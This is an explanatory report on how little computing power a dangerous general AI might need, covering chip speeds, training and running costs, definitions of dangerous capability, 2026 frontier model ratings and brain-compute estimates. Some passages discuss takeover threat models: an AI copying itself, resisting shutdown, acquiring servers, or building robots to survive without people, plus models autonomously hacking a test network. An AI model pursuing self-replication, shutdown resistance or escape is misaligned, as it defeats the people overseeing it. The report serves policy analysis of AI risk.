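# How little computing power could dangerous general AI need?

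## What is being estimated and in what units

The minimum compute for dangerous general AI is the least computing power with which any method, discovered or not, could produce or run an AI system that has broad abilities and could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows the figure, and published guesses range from the power of a 1980s home computer to an amount that will always require data centers. The most concrete version of the question is whether a single gaming computer could ever train such a system, or run one trained elsewhere. The answer matters to policy because many proposals for restraining AI depend on finding and watching large collections of chips. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis, Barnett (2026) judges that this kind of control would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous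 model.

### Operations, speed and memory

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of operations per second. Training a model requires a total number of FLOP, while running the finished model at a given pace requires a certain number of FLOP/s, so a figure for one can't be used for the other. This report writes large numbers as powers of ten, so 1e13 means a 1 followed by 13 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

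A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles the speed. NVIDIA lists its RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, at 82.6 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and about 165 trillion with 16-bit numbers on the circuits meant for AI. The newer RTX 5090 ranges from 105 trillion at 32 bits to 1,676 trillion at 4 bits, a sixteenfold difference. Anyone who claims that a gaming card matches an estimate of what AI needs should therefore state the precision. Developers cannot keep gaining speed this way indefinitely, because the common formats have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower.

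A machine needs enough memory as well as enough speed. A neural network consists largely of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer has to hold them in memory while the network runs. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, enough for 12 billion parameters at 16 bits (two bytes) each or 48 billion at 4 bits each, before any allowance for working space.

### How large current machines and training runs are

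Training a language model has two main stages, which Kaplan describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Training compute is the total computation used in both stages.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In *AI* (2026), Parekh relays New York Times figures that rise from 1.8e19 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 1e27 for its GPT-6 Astra, somewhat above Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

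The largest training runs are a poor guide to how much compute a capable model needs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including models that pushed the frontier of capability, took less than 1e26 FLOP each, and many took far less, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov takes the statement to be consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Similarly, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on the later stages of training with a smaller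 model.

| Hardware or training run | Date | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 2022 | 8.3e13 FLOP/s at 32-bit; 1.7e14 at 16-bit |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 2025 | 1.0e14 FLOP/s at 32-bit; 2.1e14 at 16-bit |
| Nvidia H100 data-center chip | 2022 | about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit |
| Largest known AI data center (New Carlisle, about 700,000 H100 equivalents) | 2026 | about 7e20 FLOP/s at 16-bit |
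| Training of GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8e19 FLOP |
| Training of most Claude models | 2026 | under 1e26 FLOP each |
| Training of Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5e26 FLOP |
| Training of GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 1e27 FLOP |

The H100 is no longer the newest data-center chip, but the industry still measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents. At 16-bit precision, an H100 is only about six times as fast as the gaming card. A data center differs from a gaming computer mostly in the number of chips, along with the memory and wiring that let them work as one machine.

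An RTX 4090 gaming graphics card running nonstop for a year at its full 32-bit speed would perform 2.6e21 FLOP. At that rate, it could repeat the training of GPT-1 in two and a half days, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 190,000 years. Finishing that run on one card in a year would require cutting the computation needed by more than five orders of magnitude, or waiting for much faster cards.

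### Why a model needs thousands of chips to make and only a few to run

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, and that running it takes a single cluster of a few. When a standard language model runs, each token (a word or a piece of one) takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter. The hardware gap comes mainly from the number of tokens rather than this threefold difference, because training must process trillions of tokens while a user wants a few at a time.

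Take Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and suppose a training text of 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly what Meta used. Then

training compute ≈ 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.5e13 ≈ 3.6e25 FLOP.

A single H100 chip sustaining 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 2,900 years to finish the run. Hardware and methods keep improving, so a run that started later would overtake a very long one. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Finishing in three months would take between 11,000 and 12,000 of these chips. The number of chips needed therefore depends on the time allowed as well as the total amount of computation.

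Running the same model takes about 8e11 operations per token. Generating ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, therefore takes 8e12 FLOP/s, about a tenth of what one RTX 4090 can do at 32 bits. Judged by operations alone, a gaming card could easily run this model.

*Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that the model needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory with 16-bit numbers, more than the 640 gigabytes on a standard server with eight H100s. Holding it would take 14 H100s or 44 gaming cards. Storing the parameters at 4 bits shrinks them to about 200 gigabytes, which would fit on nine gaming cards, not counting working space, but this usually reduces quality somewhat.

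Memory has to be fast as well as large, since the chip must read the parameters again for every step of output. Nvidia's H200 is the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, and Wing VC reports that it produces up to 1.9 times as much output from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no increase in FLOP/s. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, likewise note that performance at running models can improve much more than raw speed suggests. A claim that some future AI "needs only 1e14 FLOP/s" therefore leaves out how much memory it needs and how fast that memory must be.

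This arithmetic covers one copy answering one user. Companies that serve millions of people run many copies on many chips, and a system may need many copies, or long reasoning before each answer, to do anything dangerous. Barnett also warns that the sharp division between training and running reflects how AI is currently built and may blur. A system that kept learning while it worked, as people do, would spread part of its training computation over its working life.

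### Four costs

Besides running one copy and training from scratch, two other costs come up in arguments about cheap AI.

One quantity is the computation needed to train a model when a stronger one already exists to learn from. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, and get a more capable model than the same computation would produce from raw text. The figure for the small model then leaves out the computation used to train the large one. In the extreme case, nobody has to train a new model. By Barnett's figures, the parameters of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, so anyone who can download that much can have the model and needs computation only to run or modify it.

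The FLOP figure for a finished model also leaves out the compute used to find the training method. Before a final training run, a company tries out many ideas at smaller scale and drops most of them. This research compute can be large. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) describes bigger data centers as a means to more and larger experiments as well as larger final runs. Epoch AI has to infer the split between research and final runs from companies' accounts, by matching their spending to models released some months later. Outsiders see little of this split, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how they allocate their compute.

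Different developers and users need different amounts of computing. The first developer of a dangerous system needs computing for research, training and running the system. A later developer who reads the published method skips most of the research, and a thief who copies the parameters needs only enough computing to run the system. So hobbyists might one day run such a system on a gaming computer even if none ever creates one from nothing on that hardware. Barnett also points out that running models that can automate AI research could drive fast progress in methods without a large training run.

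### Ceilings and floors

If a system with a certain ability took 1e26 FLOP to train, the minimum training compute for that ability is at most 1e26 FLOP. Later systems can lower this upper bound, but it can rise only if the original count was wrong. For abilities that no machine yet has, the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, serves as the example, although people must first estimate how many operations its activity is equivalent to.

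A lower bound is much harder to establish, because proving that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians can do this for some simple tasks. For example, any method that sorts ten items by comparing two at a time needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, because the items can be in 3,628,800 different orders and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that remain. There is no comparable proof for doing original science or planning a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone would state the theorem.

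Physics and information theory set some lower bounds, but the ones that are easy to derive are very low. A system that must take account of every pixel in a high-definition video at 30 frames a second has to perform at least one operation per pixel, or about 6e7 operations a second. The RTX 4090 is more than a million times faster than that, and a dangerous system might not need to watch video at all. There is also a lower bound on memory, because a system that must recall patternless facts without looking them up needs at least as many bits of memory as those facts contain.

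Most published "lower bounds" on the compute for general AI are guesses rather than proofs or physical limits. Some treat an upper bound as a lower bound, as when someone argues that because the brain performs a certain number of operations per second, a machine will need at least as many. Others start from the smallest model that has passed some test so far, which depends on the methods available at the time. Such numbers can still be sensible estimates of the minimum, and someone with good reasons to think the brain is efficient may be right to put the minimum near the brain's compute. Each estimate should be given a probability and judged by the reasons behind it.

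A ceiling applies only to the computing power that the example actually used. If a small model learned from a large one and runs on a gaming card, we know that a gaming card is enough to run a model with those abilities, but not whether anyone could have trained it on that card without the large model.

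## Which capability counts as dangerous

Estimates of the computing power needed for dangerous AI depend on which ability counts as dangerous, and people who publish them often have different abilities in mind. One person may mean a program that helps a beginner break into computers, while another means a system that can do original science. Their estimates can then differ a thousandfold even if they agree on everything about computers and brains.

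Loosening a definition of dangerous capability can lower the minimum computing power required or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, because every system that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Many of the definitions in use overlap without one containing the other, so their minimums can't be ranked this way.

### Expert help in one field

A model may count as dangerous because it gives someone help that would otherwise have to come from an expert. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards that different abilities require, uses a threshold of this kind for biology and chemistry. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it helps a person with only basic training create a known biological or chemical threat meaningfully more than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI wants to prevent harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people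 or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Under this definition, the user supplies the intention, money and physical labor, and the model only has to supply the expertise the user lacks. This lowers the minimum computing power, probably by a lot, because a specialist model does not need most of a general model's knowledge, though it still has to store or look up the facts of its field.

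The definition doesn't fit narrow scientific software well. A program that predicts how proteins behave can't hold a conversation or make a plan, yet a trained biologist might get more dangerous help from it than from a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, takes this possibility seriously enough to study safeguards for downloadable protein models. It found that leaving dangerous material out of their training data works, but that further training may undo this protection. Such a program could meet a threshold for expert help without being general AI. An estimate based on expert help alone may therefore give the minimum computing power for a dangerous tool, which is lower than the minimum for dangerous general AI.

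### Parity with people

Other estimates require a machine to match people across a wide range of tasks. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, Aguirre (2019) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how much computing power a human-level machine would need. To qualify, a machine had to think at roughly human speed and either be a full emulation of a brain, pass a strong Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person) or reach what the site calls human-machine intelligence parity. In January 2023 the median of 108 forecasts was 3e17 FLOP/s, the combined 32-bit speed of about 3,600 RTX 4090 gaming cards.

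The median forecast for *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability*, which Aguirre posted on the site as Anthony, had fallen to 1.1e17 FLOP/s by about November 2024. The spread is more informative than the median, with the middle half of the forecast running from 3.6e14 to 3.1e19 FLOP/s, or from four gaming cards to about 370,000. Forecasters gave a 7 percent chance that the answer is below 1e12 FLOP/s, around an eightieth of one card, and a nearly 5 percent chance that it is above 1e26, over 100,000 times the speed of the largest known data center.

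Metaculus uses an exam to define human-machine intelligence parity. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students from leading universities, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers choose questions that favor the students, and everyone may use the internet. The machine passes if a blind marker scores it above at least two of the three students. In late 2025, forecasters on Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) gave a 96 percent chance that a machine would pass by then.

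The exam lasts only two hours, so a machine could pass it and still fail at a project that takes several weeks, and most ways of causing a catastrophe would take that long. The exam is also broad, so a system that could break into almost any network might fail it for knowing no physics. Its breadth raises the estimate of the minimum computing power while its shortness lowers it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

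"Parity" is also a loose word. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, the ARC Prize Foundation found that OpenAI's Astra model had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, because it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), argues that it does. Under a definition that generous, existing models already set an upper limit on the minimum computing power needed, but whether they pass the two-hour exam is unknown until someone runs it.

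Another problem with using the FLOP/s forecast as a guide to the minimum is that it concerns the machine people build five years after the first demonstration, and that machine may be wasteful. An emulated brain would be especially wasteful if it copied all of the biology along with the thinking. A laptop can multiply two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, but multiplying them directly is much quicker.

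### Research and invention

A system that never harmed anyone directly could still be dangerous if it sped up the development of one that would. OpenAI has two thresholds for this. A model reaches the lower one, High, when it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical when it fully automates AI research. The evidence could be a research agent better than any human scientist, or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

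This ability is narrower than parity, since an AI researcher needs to write code, run experiments and judge the results but does not need to know any biology. That should lower the minimum compute for running one copy. But research also uses compute for experiments. The same model might transform a company that owns 100,000 chips and achieve little on one gaming card, so the one-fifth test measures the model and the company's computers together. The total compute could stay small if most advances in method come from thinking, a possibility Barnett allows for when he warns of fast progress without large training runs. If they come mainly from large experiments, the estimate should include the compute for those experiments.

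A much higher bar is the ability to invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory and design early computers. This threshold is appealing because it requires a system to work out how to do things nobody has taught it. One or a few such systems could probably arrange the making and release of a new pandemic pathogen by themselves, whereas a system that can only pass exams might pose no such threat.

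The von Neumann bar sets the minimum computing power higher than a bar based on any ability that ordinary people have. It also excludes many systems that could be dangerous. Almost everyone who has caused mass deaths was far less gifted than von Neumann, and a thousand copies of a merely competent system might also cause them. There is also no obvious way to test whether a system meets the bar, since a program could surpass him at proving theorems and be very bad at running a laboratory.

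Some people who use this higher bar estimate much less compute than the Metaculus forecasters do, about 1e14 FLOP/s, or roughly one gaming card. As claims about the minimum, the two figures contradict each other. A machine as inventive as von Neumann would surely outscore two graduate students, so parity cannot require more compute than that machine does. Both figures can be right only if the forecast describes what people will build. Developers might reach parity by brute force, with an enormous version of today's language models, years before anyone has the ideas needed to build a machine as inventive as von Neumann. That machine might then need little compute.

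### Models that could become dangerous

Barnett casts the net much wider. In his analysis a model is "catastrophically dangerous" if it can do any of the following:

- cause catastrophic harm directly;
- substantially help to develop a system that can;
- become directly harmful after modification;
- become, after modification, a substantial help in developing a harmful system.

A model needs to meet only one of these four criteria, so the minimum computing power under the definition is the smallest of the four minimums. The definition therefore gives a lower figure than a test of direct harm could.

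Barnett draws the line there because, once a dangerous model exists, a government can hardly prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy, so a policy that waits for direct harm may start too late. But the word "modified" makes it hard to put a number on the minimum. With enough further training, a network with random parameters can become a capable model, so in that sense every sufficiently large network is already dangerous. A usable definition has to limit the compute used for modification. For a question about hobbyists, a natural limit would be the 2.6e21 FLOP that one RTX 4090 can do in a year.

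"Substantially" also needs a threshold. Barnett argues that existing AI systems are not catastrophically dangerous and would let people keep running them. OpenAI has since rated a model High for AI self-improvement. Whether that counts as substantial help is a matter of judgment, and the answer can greatly change the minimum computing power.

### Copies, speed and survival without people

For any capability, the computing power needed to run the AI depends on how many copies must work at once. Suppose one copy takes 1e14 FLOP/s. Breaking into a company might take a single copy, but doing the work of a million people would take a million copies, or 1e20 FLOP/s, which is about a seventh of the computing power of the largest known data center. Training compute doesn't depend on the number of copies, because copying the parameters takes almost no computation.

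Extra running compute can also make up for a lack of ability, because a weaker model that reasons for longer or tries more often may do what a stronger one does at the first attempt. AISI found that raising the cap on how much compute an AI agent may use in a test changes how difficult a task it can solve. A threshold should therefore specify how much compute the model may use while running, as well as a list of tasks.

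The Metaculus question requires human speed, but a slower system could still be dangerous in many ways. A system at a fifth of human speed needs a fifth of the FLOP/s and takes five times as long. A slow system can also get by with less fast memory, since it can keep its parameters on an ordinary disk and read them in piece by piece. But some attacks would fail if they were too slow. A break-in that takes five hours at full speed would take three weeks at a hundredth of the speed, which might still work if nobody was watching. At a ten-thousandth it would take almost six years, and the network would have changed long before then.

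Another choice is whether the system has to be able to survive without people. An AI that wiped out humanity would have to keep the power on, mine metals and replace worn-out chips, and if it could not, it would have a reason to keep people around. Whether it could depends partly on how much compute it needs to control robots. Suppose it had one server, a solar panel and a single remote-controlled robot on an otherwise empty Earth. If a gaming card can control a robot, the first robot might build a second out of salvaged parts, and the two could then build more. The plan would fail if each robot needed a data center with 10,000 high-end chips. Simpler software could handle routine movements and let one AI direct several robots, but this would only divide the number of chips needed per robot by some factor.

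OpenAI monitors for a weaker form of independence, in which a model can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep running. Such a model could rent servers but would still depend on people to build them. Full self-sufficiency greatly raises the minimum computing power, because it takes many copies and skill in every trade that a chip industry relies on. It is the right requirement for asking whether an AI could permanently replace humanity, but it is too strict for catastrophes in general, because an AI that started a pandemic would have caused a catastrophe even if it stopped working when the power failed.

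### Whether danger depends on what defenders have

Some people object that the danger depends on the gap between the AI that careless people have and the AI that protects everyone else, rather than on a fixed threshold. With the same methods, a large system will almost certainly remain more capable than a small one. If a gaming computer can run a human-level AI, a huge data center can run a far more capable one, and governments and careful companies own the data centers. They could use their systems to find security flaws before attackers do, watch for new diseases and develop vaccines.

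Under a strictly relative definition, a system is dangerous only when it is close to the best in the world. The compute it needs then has no fixed minimum. It will rise for as long as the largest systems grow, and a gaming card will never be enough. One could conclude from this that dangerous AI will always need a data center, but that conclusion would rest on the definition rather than on evidence about how little compute intelligence requires.

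The argument works best for hacking. Once defenders have found and repaired a flaw, a weaker model that discovers it later gains nothing. Defenders also have some head start. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that one can't predict from this result whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps of 2026. OpenAI's threshold is partly relative to defenses because it refers to "hardened" targets, which take more ability to attack as defenses improve.

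The reply is that making a pandemic is an absolute ability. A virus infects people no matter how clever the largest AI systems are, unless someone has already used those systems to prepare. Their owners might not do so because they fail to coordinate, because defense costs far more than attack, or because they are busy with something else. In 2023, the world had many intelligent people and powerful institutions but still had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them.

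A related objection is that only the first human-level systems matter, since they will barely fit on the largest clusters and will be around to help when systems that need less computing power arrive. But researchers try far more ideas on small clusters than on large ones, so a radically better method might appear on modest hardware first. People would also still have to follow a helpful AI's advice.

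The reply seems right about biology and weaker about computers, where a repair can reach millions of machines in days. Even in biology the ability is not entirely absolute, because stockpiled vaccines or better air filtering would make a given pathogen less deadly and so raise the skill that a catastrophe requires. It is sensible to keep an absolute threshold but measure it against the world's defenses as of a stated date. Larger models then count as protection once somebody has put them to use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was urging such use in December 2026, when it called on organizations to reassess their resilience at once, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

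### Where the models of 2026 stand

OpenAI's ratings show how capable one leading company thinks its models are. Other companies have their own frameworks, so a model can meet one developer's threshold without meeting another's. The table shortens the wording of the thresholds and adds the ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in November, from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

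| Field | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a person with basic training create a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | High |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Critical |
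| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research | High |

In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any field. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how, in tests led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

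Outside testers confirm a large jump in hacking ability. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges classed as hard, compared with 17 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top class. For biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from earlier ones and no distinct step up.

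AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168. No model had finished AISI's earlier, weaker network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

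The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is good evidence that a model can find and follow a new route into a well-built network. It is much weaker evidence about companies with alert defenders, and it is not evidence about biology or survival without people.

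The $168 price also doesn't show that little computing power is enough, though it does suggest that each attack takes a modest number of operations. In early 2023, a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips rented for under $10 an hour. Spending all $168 on such a server would buy about 17 hours and at most 1.5e20 FLOP, which an RTX 4090 could match in about eleven days at its 16-bit speed. Newer chips do more per dollar, so the true figure could be several times higher, but a patient hobbyist could still run that many operations.

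The hobbyist lacks the model. A frontier model is almost certainly far too large for the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. A company can keep one copy of the parameters in a data center and share it among many users, who each pay for a few hours of use. The price of one run also covers at most a small fraction of the training cost. A model that needs less computing power may one day do the same work, but the low price of a run is no evidence that such a model exists, or that anyone could train it on a gaming card.

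## The running brain as an existence proof

People have the abilities that most definitions of dangerous AI require, and they owe them to an organ that weighs about 1.5 kilograms. Many conclude that general AI can't need more than a certain amount of computing power. Their argument has three premises:

1. Human brains have the general abilities in question.
2. A brain produces those abilities by computing, and other hardware could do the same computing.
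3. A brain does a finite amount of computing, which a computer could match with some number N of operations per second.

The minimum compute for running a system with those abilities is therefore at most N FLOP/s, even if nobody yet knows how to write the software. This bound doesn't cover training, since an adult brain has already done most of its learning.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is the safest, but it applies only to individual brains. A physicist's brain shows that N is enough for physics, and a surgeon's brain shows the same for surgery, but neither shows that N is enough for one machine with both sets of skills.

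The ceiling for a machine as inventive as John von Neumann is about the same as for an ordinary person. Healthy adult brains differ in size by at most about a factor of two, which hardly matters when estimates of N differ by factors of thousands. For an AI that could survive without people, the ceiling is N multiplied by the number of people whose work it would have to do.

More people dispute that thinking is computing. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that mathematicians can recognize truths that no fixed program could prove. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist in following rules. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, mentions these skeptics but assumes, without defending it, that thinking is computing.

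The premise requires less than it seems to, though. A machine only has to produce suitable outputs from the same inputs, whether or not it is conscious or thinks as people do. Some models already find unknown flaws in well-protected browsers, which used to take rare human skill. A skeptic now has to name a dangerous ability that computers will never have.

The brain might also use quantum effects. An ordinary computer could still imitate it in principle, but might need vastly more operations, which would make N enormous. Carlsmith sets this possibility aside and considers only ordinary computers.

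N is almost certainly finite, but that fact alone is nearly useless. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that simulating the random behavior of single molecules in a brain would take 1e43 FLOP/s. That is more than 1e22 times the speed of the largest known data center. The argument gives a useful upper bound on N only if a computer can leave out most of the biology and still think as well as a brain.

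N is also only an upper bound. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only bridge to learn from is steel. Working out how many bricks could do the job of the steel might show that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for the funder Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated N in four ways and gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the operations a computer would need to model the brain's signals.

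Brain cells called neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along a fiber to junctions called synapses, where it usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to spike. Carlsmith reasons that events inside a cell can affect thinking only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced those signals accurately could therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

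The main sum multiplies the number of synapses by the spikes that reach each one per second and by the operations that each arrival requires:

low: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

high: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a much lower rate because spikes use energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

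One operation per spike is enough if all that matters is how far the spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to a running total. The higher figure of 100 allows for a more detailed model, which uses 40 operations to compute how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for other complications.

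The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. This could add a lot of computation, even though the brain has only about 1e11 neurons, at least a thousand times fewer than its synapses. The computer needs to process a synapse only when a spike arrives, but it may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second or more. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s in total. The top figure is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, which he thinks are more detailed than the task requires.

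He estimates that the computing power needed for learning falls in the same range or below it. He expects the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells and weak electric fields, to add little because most are slower, less precise or less common than spikes. Because these inputs are so rough, the overall range stays at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

The range could be too low. If the computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, the estimate would start at 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. Some researchers also think single neurons do far more than add up inputs. One team trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behavior of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the network needed about 1e10 FLOP/s. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result little weight because the team was predicting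 individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller network might be enough.

The estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s could also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them in place of one reliable part. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the activity appears to vary in only about ten independent ways. A program that modeled the group instead of each neuron might need much less computing power. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower estimate more convincing than those for a higher one, but adds that it is generally easier to argue that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

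Neuroscientists don't yet know how much of the brain's detail matters. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, a device engineers understand completely. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processed information.

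### Vision, energy and communication as cross-checks

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does work equivalent to 1e9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 1e12 to 1e15 calculations per second.

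However, Moravec counted only the detection of edges and motion, and the retina does more than that. Neural networks that predict the retina's output signals take about 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 1e16 and 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The whole-brain estimates from these two ways of modeling the retina therefore span eight orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith also makes an estimate from the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 takes about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, roughly the human pace. In his middle case, he supposes that matching human vision would take 100 times as much computation and that the task occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex. That 1 percent contains between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up to the whole brain gives 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.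 Other assumptions give anything from 1e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up", and the results are at most weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

The limit method estimates an upper bound of about 7e21 FLOP/s for N from the brain's energy supply and the energy physically required to erase information.

The communication method estimates the brain's computing power by comparing how fast brains and computers move information. The AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimates that the brain moves about 1e9 bytes per second over long distances, while a V100, a data-center chip from 2017, exchanges 3e11 bytes per second with other chips. If the brain's computing is no more impressive than its communication, matching it should take no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. But AI Impacts, a research group, compared the brain's signal traffic with that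 of supercomputers and arrived at 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either figure and puts little weight on them.

| Method | What it starts from | Estimate of N (FLOP/s) | RTX 4090 cards at 32-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, spikes and neuron models | 1e13 to 1e17 | 0.1 to 1,200 |
| Functional, retina | Programs that do part of the retina's job | 1e12 to 1e20 | 0.01 to 1.2 million |
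| Functional, visual cortex | An image-recognition network | 1e13 to 3e17 | 0.1 to 3,600 |
| Limit | Energy use and the cost of erasing bits | at most 1e19 to 7e21 | 120,000 to 85 million |
| Communication | How fast information moves | 1e14 or less, to 3e17 | about 1 to 3,600 |

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He sees a less than 10 percent chance that a machine would need more than 1e21 FLOP/s. These are his personal judgments, the science is unsettled, and he warns that the experts he consulted may have leaned toward low figures. He also says that none of his four methods directly gives the minimum computing power needed.

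His middle figure roughly equals the 16-bit speed of a single H100 chip. The Metaculus forecast for the machine people will actually build is 1.1e17 FLOP/s, about a hundred times higher.

### From one data-center chip to one gaming card

A low enough ceiling on the compute needed would make an old idea more plausible. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes recalls that a decade or two ago people often discussed a "brain in a box in a basement", a system that a small team builds and that improves itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or months, on very little compute. The brain can help show whether so little compute would be enough, but not whether a small team could create such a system or whether it would improve so fast.

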